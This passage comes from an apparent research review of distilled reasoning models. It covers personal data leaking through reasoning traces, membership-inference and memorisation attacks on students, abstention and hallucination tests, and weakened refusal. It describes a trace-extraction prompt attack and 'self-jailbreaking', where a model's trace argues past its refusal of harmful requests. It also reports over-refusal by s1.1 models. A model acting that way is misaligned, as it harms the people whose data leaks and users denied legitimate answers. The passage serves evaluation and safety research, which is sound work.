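| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 51.4% |
| s1-32B | 0.8% | 19.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 0.9% | 78.0% |

The four R1 students are within three points of each other and close to R1, despite their different sizes and parents. The gap between s1 and s1.1 is again large and in the same direction.

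The team read 100 traces that contained personal data to find out how it got there. In about three quarters of them, the model had written out the value, as in "The user's age is 34", before considering whether to share it. Leaks in the answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 40%, was that the model misjudged what the situation required. In 11% of cases, it assumed that whoever asked was entitled to know.

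Data can then leak from the trace in two ways. Sometimes a model finishes its trace, gives an answer and starts reasoning again within that answer. This happened in 5.6% of responses on average, and s1 had the highest rate, at 26.4%. An attacker can also ask for the trace. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat any text in the context that begins with a typical reasoning phrase such as "Okay,". In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one piece of data that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. For s1.1 the figure was 49.5%.

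The accidental leaks also affect scoring, because a test program that doesn't separate the trace from the answer properly will count data in the trace as a disclosure in the answer. This could inflate the s1.1 models' leak rates on the Enron test, so it is worth checking a sample of the recorded leaks by hand.

The length of the trace affects how much personal data leaks in both the trace and the answer. When the team forced three reasoning models to write 1,050 tokens instead of 175, improper disclosures in the answer fell by 10 points on average, but the share of traces containing personal data rose by 12 points. The two models distilled from R1 also shared less of the data they should have shared. A tester who caps the trace to save money will therefore see less personal data in the trace, and more improper disclosures in the answer, than users will.

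To improve privacy, Green and colleagues removed the personal data from the trace before the model answered. The 70B student's privacy score rose from 89% to 92%, but its utility fell from 85% to 70%. The trade-off was better for s1.1, which gained 10 points of privacy and lost 3 of utility. R1's privacy score didn't change, apparently because R1 takes personal data from the prompt rather than from its own trace when it writes the answer.

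### Later tests of reasoning and disclosure

Two studies from late 2026 compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, but neither compares a distilled student with its parent. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends earlier work on reasoning traces, which covered the user's own data, to confidential records about other people. Across four model families with a reasoning mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected data in the trace but not in the final answer.

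The paper's figures for Qwen3 8B show why a single leak rate can mislead:

| | Leaked in the answer | Leaked in the trace only | Leaked in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 55% | – | 55% |
| Reasoning on | 42% | 23% | 65% |

Reasoning made the final answers safer but made the output as a whole, including the reasoning trace, less safe. As in the earlier study, telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not help significantly. Most of the models also reasoned in English about records in German, French or Italian, so a program that searches the trace for the original wording would miss translated data.

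*Loose Lips* (2026) studies conversations between two agents, one of which holds private information. The reasoning versions of Qwen models generally leaked more than the non-reasoning versions, though both 4B versions were among the models that leaked most. Models that completed more of the task also tended to leak more, and the Llama models completed the least and leaked the least.

The Qwen3 8B results and *Loose Lips* differ on whether reasoning makes the visible output safer. The Qwen3 8B study scored replies to requests for protected records, while *Loose Lips* tested an agent that had to share some information to make progress. Testers should choose the setup closer to the intended use and, in either case, measure task completion as well as leaks.

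### Memorised training data

A model has *memorised* a training example if it can reproduce it. In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of the example, and the model continues by always choosing the most probable next token. If its next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the example counts as memorised.

*Membership inference* requires less from the model, because the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained on a hospital's collection of cancer cases, for example, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Attackers usually look for records to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

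Testers often summarise the success of such attacks with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen record from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Both tests require deciding which data to check for leaks. A student could reveal its parent's training data, the examples used for distillation, or data used to train only the teacher.

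Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much of the distillation data models memorised and how much of that memorisation came through the teacher. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million passages of web text, then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. The baseline learned from the text in the ordinary way, while the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. They repeated this with two other model families.

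| Family | Student memorised | Baseline memorised | Baseline ÷ student | Teacher memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 2.4 | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 4.4 | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.3 | 3.45% |

The students memorised less than half as much as the baselines and predicted new text better. The difference in training targets may explain why. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the exact next word, even in a passage it can't otherwise predict, and a small model can do that by memorising the passage. A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities can instead spread probability over several possible words.

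That explanation doesn't apply to R1's students, which learned only from the teacher's text. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained another Pythia student in a similar way. The teacher received the first 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the rest, and the student trained on the result with the ordinary loss. It memorised 0.07% of the original passages, the same as the first student, which was trained on probabilities. But of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student trained on text reproduced 50 and the first student reproduced 18, a 2.7-fold difference by the paper's count.

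Fifty passages out of a million is a small number, but even one would matter if it contained a password. The text-trained student's low overall rate may understate how much it memorised. The test checks for the original passages, but this student mostly trained on the teacher's versions of them, and it could have memorised thousands of those without affecting the score.

Developers can remove much of the risk before training the student. Passages that students memorise tend to be easy for the teacher to predict and repetitive enough to compress well. A simple classifier using predictability and compressibility found every memorised passage in the test samples. At the precision the paper reports, it would also flag only about 2,000 harmless passages in a million. When the team removed all 706 passages that the first student had memorised and trained again, the new student memorised only four.

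### Private data that only the teacher saw

Suppose a company trains a large model on its customers' emails, then distils it using public questions and releases only the student. The student was not trained on the emails themselves, so the company might consider them safe.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for six distillation methods in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They divided about 11,000 instructions with human-written answers into two halves, trained the teacher on one and used the other for distillation. Then they ran seven membership attacks on the students to identify the examples used to train the teacher. The models came from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families.

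No method gave full protection. Whichever method had produced the student, at least one attack reached an AUC of at least 0.60 on the largest GPT-2 student and at least 0.64 on the largest OPT student. The highest AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the best attacks on the teachers. Smaller students leaked less but also performed worse.

These numbers describe the average record. An attacker who wants to be confident about one person cares more about how many records the attack identifies with few false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, guessing would find 5% of the teacher's records, and the attacks on the GPT-2 students found 6% to 7% on average. Most of these attacks would therefore provide poor evidence about a particular person.

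The method closest to reasoning distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written, was among the leakiest, especially at low false alarm rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher sometimes repeats sentences from its private data, and the student then trains on them. This agrees with the Pythia result that training on text passes on more of the teacher's memorised data than training on probabilities.

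The paper also reports that students memorise 11.35% of the same samples as their teachers. This is the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens out of 32. A sample could count even if both reproduced only a few, so the percentage isn't comparable with the exact 50-token matches in the Pythia experiment.

A student model needs testing for both memorisation and membership inference, because the two tests can give opposite results. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, where the AUC came close to 0.90. They worked worst on tasks such as classification and questions about a supplied text, where memorisation was highest.

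### Membership after on-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates its own response to each question, and the teacher provides probabilities for the next token at each step. Developers increasingly give the teacher, but not the student, a reference answer to improve the teacher's guidance.

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) showed that the student model can still reveal which records the teacher used. They attacked 15 student models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, testing each with 512 records from the training data and 512 others.

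The attacker has a candidate record, consisting of a question and its reference answer, and gives both to the student to produce eight new responses. Separately, the attacker trains eight comparison models on similar data without the candidate. For each token $y_t$ in a response, the attack computes

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_k \log p_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $p_k$ is the probability under comparison model $k$. A positive $d_t$ means that the student found the token more probable than every comparison model did. The attack averages these gaps over all the tokens, giving negative ones only a small weight. In one of the mathematics students, just 7% of tokens had a positive gap, but about 83% of the largest gaps came from records in the training data.

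The attack reached an average AUC of 0.875. The strongest existing attack on each student averaged 0.614, partly because they rely on the student giving the reference answer a high probability, which on-policy distillation doesn't directly train it to do. With the same eight responses, the best existing attack reached 0.826. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the student's responses, and the new scoring formula added a little.

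This attack requires the complete record, the student's starting checkpoint, the teacher, the training settings and a supply of similar data. The main version also requires token probabilities, though Lu and colleagues found that some leakage remains when the attacker sees only text. If a student is publicly downloadable, anyone can get its token probabilities, and its model card often names the parent and teacher.

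### Testing a student trained on traces

None of the three studies of training data trained its students on a fixed collection of reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did.

| Study | What the student trained on | Teacher's reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | Web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic text | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary instructions and answers | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Its own responses to reasoning problems, guided by a teacher | No fixed traces |

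Green and colleagues included models distilled from R1 in their disclosure tests, but those tests covered only data in the prompt. Studies have yet to measure how much distilled reasoning models memorise, or how much of a teacher's private data reaches them through its reasoning traces.

s1.1 is a good place to start because its 1,000 training examples are public. A tester would give the model each question with the first 50 tokens of its trace and count exact matches for the next 50. The parent should get the same prompts, since it may already know some of the problems from the web. The tester also needs R1 traces that weren't in the training set. R1 uses many stock phrases, and a student that has learned them will sometimes match a trace it has never seen.

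A company distilling its own model can test whether the student leaks data that only the teacher saw. It adds invented customer records with random phone numbers to the teacher's training data, distils as usual, and then tries to extract the numbers from the student. A second set of invented records, which no model trained on, shows how often the student produces a correct number by chance. The company should also search the teacher's traces for the planted numbers before training the student, because removing them at that point takes almost no effort.

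## Testing behaviour on unfamiliar and unanswerable questions

A question is *out of distribution* for a student if it differs in kind from the student's training examples. Much of what people ask is out of distribution for a student trained mostly on mathematics and code. Because DeepSeek filtered its traces for correct answers, its students were also trained on hundreds of thousands of hard problems that were all solvable. Real users ask questions that a student may be unable to answer as asked, because they concern last week's news, leave out facts or start from false assumptions.

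| Kind of question | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Later than the training data | Who won last week's election? | Warn that the model's information may be out of date |
| Missing fact | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |
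| Other subject or task | A medical exam question, or a letter in exactly three paragraphs | Do at least as well as the parent |
| Other language | A school maths problem in Swahili | Give the answer it would give in English |

### Scoring abstention

The dog and leopard examples come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). *AbstentionBench* counts a response as abstention if it avoids a direct answer by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out the flaw in the question.

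*Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. *Precision* is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Here is an invented test with 100 questions of each kind:

| | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 66 | 8 | 66% | 89% |
| Student | 46 | 4 | 46% | 92% |
| Model that always abstains | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

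The student has the best precision because it seldom abstains, so precision alone would hide this problem. Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 real questions were unanswerable, the same parent would abstain correctly on 33 and needlessly on 76, and its precision would fall to 30%. Its rate of needless abstention would still be 8%, so that rate is better than precision to report alongside recall.

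### Abstention before and after distillation

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, a false premise or an answer that has since changed. Others are subjective, lack key facts or leave the user's meaning unclear. The models Kirichenko and colleagues tested include two distilled students, each of which they compared with its true parent.

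| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (parent) | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (parent) | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |

The paper's headline drop of 24% is the average of these two losses, 20 and 28 percentage points. The 70B student scored slightly below the 49% of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 70B.

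Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the students' best subjects. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in standard problems, which usually removed the numbers needed to solve them. The students often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

The test procedure may explain part of the gap. The program stopped each trace after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", which encourages a definite reply. The token limit is probably not a cause, because allowing s1.1 more reasoning raised its accuracy while its recall stayed flat or fell. The added words could contribute, which a tester can check by leaving them out. The judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

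A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both chat and reasoning models without much loss of precision. The parent and student are both worth testing with and without such a prompt, since a student that abstains when told to is easier to deploy safely.

AbstentionBench also covers Tülu 3, a family of Llama-based models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model. These losses are much smaller than the students', but the Tülu models did not learn to write long traces in that stage, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

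### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) let models finish their own reasoning traces, with up to 10,000 tokens per response. They tested reasoning models from six families on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school maths questions, some with one quantity removed. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing.

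Even so, the reasoning models abstained correctly less often than they answered correctly. Their instruct versions did the opposite overall, a result driven by four of the six pairs. Only one of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is an R1 student, and it was compared with its instruct sibling. The study therefore shows a weakness of reasoning models in general and doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

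The traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. In the four models that the team later retrained, they averaged 1,261 tokens for unanswerable questions and 1,055 for answerable ones. The models usually detected that something was missing within the first quarter of a trace but continued reasoning, sometimes by assuming a "common" value for the missing number. The 83 people in a parallel experiment spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

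This suggests that the models can recognise the problem but don't act on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a remedy, using reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 5 and abstains, it earns 1.

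Retraining raised the models' rate of correct abstention by 14.7 points according to the abstract and 17.5 points according to the results section. It also shortened their traces by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. A plain penalty on length lowered accuracy by 9 points. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

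A tester can check any student model for this failure by counting how many of its reasoning traces mention the missing fact and how many of those end in abstention. The two counts show whether the model usually fails to identify the missing fact or identifies it and answers anyway.

### News from after the training data

Kini and colleagues asked the models about news from 2023, which their training data should cover, and from August to December 2025, which is too recent for it to cover. Models should refuse the later questions more often. The R1 students refused 8.2% of these later questions, the audit's five chat models 24.5% and the s1.1 models 77.4%. The table uses matched baselines, averaged from the results for each model.

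| Models | Refused, 2023 | Refused, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct siblings of the R1 students | 11.5% | 26.7% | 15.2 points |
| R1 students | 5.0% | 8.2% | 3.1 points |
| Parents of the s1.1 models | 10.9% | 23.3% | 12.4 points |
| s1.1 models | 73.6% | 77.4% | 3.8 points |

The R1 students answer almost everything and the s1.1 models refuse almost everything. Both fail because the date of a question makes little difference to whether they answer it. The 14B student is the most extreme case. The percentages are consistent with a set of 230 later questions, of which it refused one and its sibling refused 56. A user who sees an answer from that student cannot tell whether the model had any basis for it. The s1.1 models' refusals on the 2025 questions are no more useful, since these models are almost as likely to refuse a question they could answer.

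The s1.1 models' high refusal rate also conflicts with AbstentionBench, where s1.1-32B abstained too rarely. The audit tested smaller models, which may explain some of the difference. Unfinished or badly formatted responses could explain more of it, as they probably did on the moral scenarios. AbstentionBench, by contrast, forced every trace to end in an answer.

The models' low accuracy limits what the date split can show. The chat models matched the expected answer exactly on only 6.3% of the 2023 questions. When responses that contained the right answer among other words were also counted, the R1 students got 13.5% right and their siblings 15.5%. So for most of the supposedly answerable questions, refusing would have been better than the answer the models gave.

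Some of the later questions were also answerable. By the same generous count, the siblings got 14.8% of them right and the students 14.6%, about the same share as for 2023. One question was which illness could be more severe in the US this year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, and a model can guess "flu" without having read any recent news.

A better test would start with older questions that both models answer correctly in several attempts, then add newer ones whose answers neither can guess. It would also tell the models that they may answer "I don't know". Kini and colleagues told the models to give only the exact answer, which discourages them from admitting uncertainty.

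### Factual errors and confidence

A model *hallucinates* when it presents invented or false information as fact. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well four R1 students and their true parents recalled facts, using 4,326 difficult questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA.

| Student | SimpleQA correct: parent → student | TriviaQA correct: parent → student |
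|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Only the 8B Llama student did much worse than its parent on both tests. The pretrained parents needed three worked examples to answer in the right form, and the team gave the students the same examples to keep the comparison fair. Worked examples make R1 perform worse, so the students might have done better without them.

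These figures measure accuracy, and lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because a model that says "I don't know" scores the same as one that invents a name. Testers should count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, then compare how many wrong answers each model gives.

Yao and colleagues also examined *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

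$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a student gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 at 50% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and 0 points, so the error is 15 points.

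Yao and colleagues found poor calibration both in models made by distillation alone and in models made by reinforcement learning alone. The models' internal activations had also lost some of the information about whether an answer was likely to be right. These problems make it harder to use a model's token probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning did better, with all four in the study beating their baselines on both sets of questions. R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that R1 hallucinates more than V3 on three other tests, TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, and that R1's students hallucinate more than their instruct siblings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey,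 reports conflicting results but concludes that growing evidence points to more hallucination in reasoning models. The results probably conflict partly because SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while HaluEval tests whether a model can judge if a statement is false.

The training recipes also differ in too many ways to identify a cause. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that data, rewards and optimisation all change together in such pairs. To test the effect of rewards, it recommends starting every version from the same checkpoint, keeping everything else fixed and repeating the training with several random seeds.

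### Following instructions

Zhao and colleagues ran IFEval and MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, on the four students from their refusal test and on the students' parents. IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as ending with a given phrase. A response passes only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

| Student | IFEval: parent → student | MMLU-Pro: parent → student |
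|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.8% → 34.2% | 54.4% → 39.0% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.3% → 54.2% | 67.1% → 58.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 77.3% → 37.3% | 67.1% → 43.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8% → 76.9% | 70.5% → 71.6% |

The R1 student lost the least, as it did on refusal. Its losses on IFEval could be small slips. In one case it planned a suitable reply but then added "the" to a closing sentence that the user had specified exactly. Its traces covered the content of the request but tended to leave out the format.

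Much of the ability to follow instructions remains in the distilled model's parameters. When Zhao and colleagues limited s1.1-32B's reasoning to a concise summary, its IFEval score rose to about 60%, a relative gain of 60%, but was still 17 points below its parent's.

The fall in s1.1's MMLU-Pro score needs the same caution. The model beat its parent on AbstentionBench's answerable questions, which would be unlikely if it had lost a third of its knowledge. Failure to finish, or to state the answer in the required form, could explain both results. Reading some of the wrong answers would show whether it does.

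### Distillation and reinforcement learning from the same parent

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a controlled comparison, which most audits lack. They trained three models from the same pretrained checkpoint, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of maths questions. The first learned from Qwen3-32B's long reasoning traces, filtered for correct answers. The second learned from the same teacher's responses with reasoning switched off. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no teacher.

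| Test | Parent | Long traces | Short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
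| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

The gains from long traces carried over to science and planning but not to code or medicine. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table.

Comparing the short-answer student with the long-trace student shows which losses come from the traces. Both lost about 27 points on IFEval, so imitating another model's maths answers was enough to cause that loss, and long reasoning can't be the main reason. On MC-TACO, only the student trained on long traces lost much.

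The HaluEval scores are weak evidence about hallucination. Each question on the test needs a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing should give about 50%. A score of 2.3% almost certainly means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most responses.

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a *transferability index*, which is its average relative gain on a group of tests divided by its average relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, applying this formula to the published scores gives 86 for the long-trace student and 84 for the reinforcement-learning model, but the paper lists 68.6 and 79.6. Nearly all of the gain comes from ACPBench, where the parent scored so low that any competent model would show a fivefold gain. Without that test, the indices are about −1 and 15, so the separate scores are a safer guide.

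Each column also represents a single model, and reinforcement learning doesn't always have the advantage. Yao and colleagues tested two models built from Qwen2.5-32B. The student distilled from R1 answered 63.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, while DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, answered 58.5% correctly. The two models' training data differed, so this comparison is less controlled than Huan and colleagues' experiment, but it is a reason to test factual recall whichever method a developer used.

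Other languages remain the least tested kind of shift. Kirichenko and colleagues used only English questions, as did Tsvilodub and colleagues. A tester can translate a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, have a native speaker check that the unanswerable ones still lack the necessary facts, and test parent and student in both languages. The tester can then compare how much each model's results change between languages, since the parent may also do worse outside English. A student can improve too, as the 8B Llama student may have done in Chinese.

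## Finding out why harmless reasoning data weakens refusal

Nothing in s1.1's training data encourages a model to help with crimes, yet the s1.1 models refuse far fewer harmful requests than their parents. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Knowing which one applies to a particular student helps a tester predict when that student will fail and what might repair it.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

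The oldest explanation is forgetting, in which fine-tuning weakens refusal because the new data doesn't reinforce it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues described this for chat models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Yong and Bach cite the paper as early evidence that training on harmless data unrelated to safety can weaken refusal.

Another explanation is that refusal was shallow from the start. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) summarises earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a chat model's reply. A reply that begins "Sorry, I can't" usually continues as a refusal. A reasoning model begins with a trace instead, so it may never produce those first words.

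The student may also have become more compliant in general. Finally, it may use its trace to reason its way out of refusing, which Yong and Bach call *self-jailbreaking*.

These explanations can overlap. Forgetting describes what training did to the parameters, and compliance describes how the resulting model behaves, so both can be true of the same student. But they predict different test results:

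| Explanation | Refusal with an empty trace | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Stays low | A control trained on short ordinary answers also loses refusals |
| General compliance | Stays low | The student also refuses fewer harmless requests |
| Shallow refusal | Recovers | The first words of the trace settle the outcome |
| Self-jailbreaking | Recovers | The outcome changes at the sentences that argue for complying |

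Zhao and colleagues' empty-trace test suggests that no single explanation is enough. With the reasoning trace left empty, the OpenThinker models recovered most of their lost refusals, but s1.1-32B recovered only about a third.

### How a trace argues for complying

In self-jailbreaking, a model finds reasons to answer a harmful request even though the user has not tried to trick it. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model reasons that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request includes no such information. In other traces, the model supposes that the question is hypothetical or meant for a story, that answering might do some good, or that the law might allow an exception.

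To count such cases, Yong and Bach had GPT-5 mark the sentences in each trace that argue for complying. They checked its labels against 250 traces, containing nearly 8,300 sentences, that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 was right about 93.9% of the traces it flagged, and it found 93.0% of the traces that contained such an argument.

The arguments don't seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in s1.1's examples. One possible source is mathematics traces that get past a difficulty by reinterpreting the problem. A student trained on these may treat an objection to a harmful request as another difficulty to get past. A tester could check this guess by retraining the student without traces that contain many reinterpretations.

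Such sentences preceded only 20% to 60% of unsafe answers, depending on the model, so the rest need another explanation.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher share, nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed and 93.7% of R1's. But they used 2,000 jailbreak prompts, whereas Yong and Bach used plain requests. Mao and Zhang's definition is also broader, and includes cases where the model recognised the danger but decided that adding a warning was enough. These made up more than 55% of their cases. Only about 41% of R1's cases involved reinterpreting the request as innocent. Those cases make up 38% of all R1's unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

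### Does recognising harm rule out forgetting?

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting because the models can still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts unsafe.

The labelling result is weaker than it looks because every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. Mixing in harmless prompts would show whether a student can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

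Even a perfect score on the mixed test wouldn't rule out forgetting, because a model can lose the tendency to refuse while still knowing what is harmful. Much of that knowledge may come from pretraining, and running the same test on the pretrained checkpoint could show whether it does. If the checkpoint labels the prompts about as well as the chat model does, the labelling ability never depended on safety training and is weak evidence about whether the effects of that training remain.

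### Compliance and harmfulness as directions

Yong and Bach also looked for the causes inside s1.1-7B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers search these lists for a *direction*, a pattern that separates one kind of behaviour from another. Yong and Bach extracted two, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness, in three steps:

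1. They wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts for each direction. For compliance, one prompt in a pair told the model always to help and the other told it always to refuse. For perceived harmfulness, the prompts told it to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe.
2. They combined these with 100 questions from XSTest and kept only the responses that followed the system prompt.
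3. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the response tokens and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

For compliance, the direction $v$ at a given layer and the score of a new activation $h$ are

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{complied}} - \bar{h}_{\text{refused}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one list and $\lVert V \rVert$ is its length. Calculating this score is called *projection*.

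Suppose a model has one layer with two activations per token, which average (3, 1) when it complies and (1, 1) when it refuses. The direction is the first average minus the second, (2, 0), which has length 2. An average compliant response scores 3 and an average refusal scores 1. Both scores are positive, so the sign means little by itself. The useful measure is the difference in score between two models, or between two points in the same trace.

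Yong and Bach took the directions from the parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because it follows system prompts better than s1.1-7B does. They projected both models' activations at the last token of each harmful prompt, before either model generated any output. In the later layers, s1.1-7B scored far higher on compliance than its parent.

The difference exists before the trace begins, so arguments in the trace can't have caused it. This fits the empty-trace result for s1.1-32B. However, "compliance" here means little more than not refusing. A student that had become more obedient in general should follow instructions better than its parent, but s1.1-32B follows them much worse.

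### What happens at the self-jailbreaking sentence

Yong and Bach next measured the additional effect of the arguments. In 102 hand-checked cases from s1.1-7B, they recorded both scores before and after the self-jailbreaking sentence. They then returned to the same point in the trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
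|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

The text before the sentence was identical in both conditions, so the sentence itself caused the shift. Some of this shift is expected, since a sentence such as "maybe it's for a story" describes the request as less harmful. The table covers only activations. Showing that these sentences cause unsafe answers would require letting the model finish from both versions and comparing the refusal rates.

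Yong and Bach changed the final answers by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. When they pushed the activations towards "harmful" just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and a stronger push increased refusals further. Pushing the activations away from compliance also restored refusals.

Since both interventions work, steering can't show which change caused the unsafe answers. Anyone repeating the experiment should also test the steering on harmless requests, because steering strong enough to make the model refuse everything would give the same result.

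The two directions seem to capture different things. Their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers asked the model to judge whether a request was harmful, pushing it away from compliance made it decline the task, while pushing it away from perceived harmfulness made it answer "safe".

The measurements of perceived harmfulness are less stable. Before the trace begins, harmful prompts score as safe when the direction comes from response tokens but as strongly unsafe when it comes from prompt tokens. The method therefore can't show whether training changed perceived harmfulness before reasoning starts. The later fall in perceived harmfulness appeared with both directions, but Yong and Bach report that comparison for only one trace.

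Self-jailbreaking sentences also don't always lead to an unsafe answer. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with some safety traces added to its data, and about 37% of the new model's safe answers still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking. The new model scored lower on compliance, which suggests self-jailbreaking works best on a model that is already inclined to comply.

Nearly all of this detailed evidence comes from s1.1-7B and from English prompts. It may not hold for R1's students, most of which started from pretrained checkpoints.

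### Where R1's students decide to refuse

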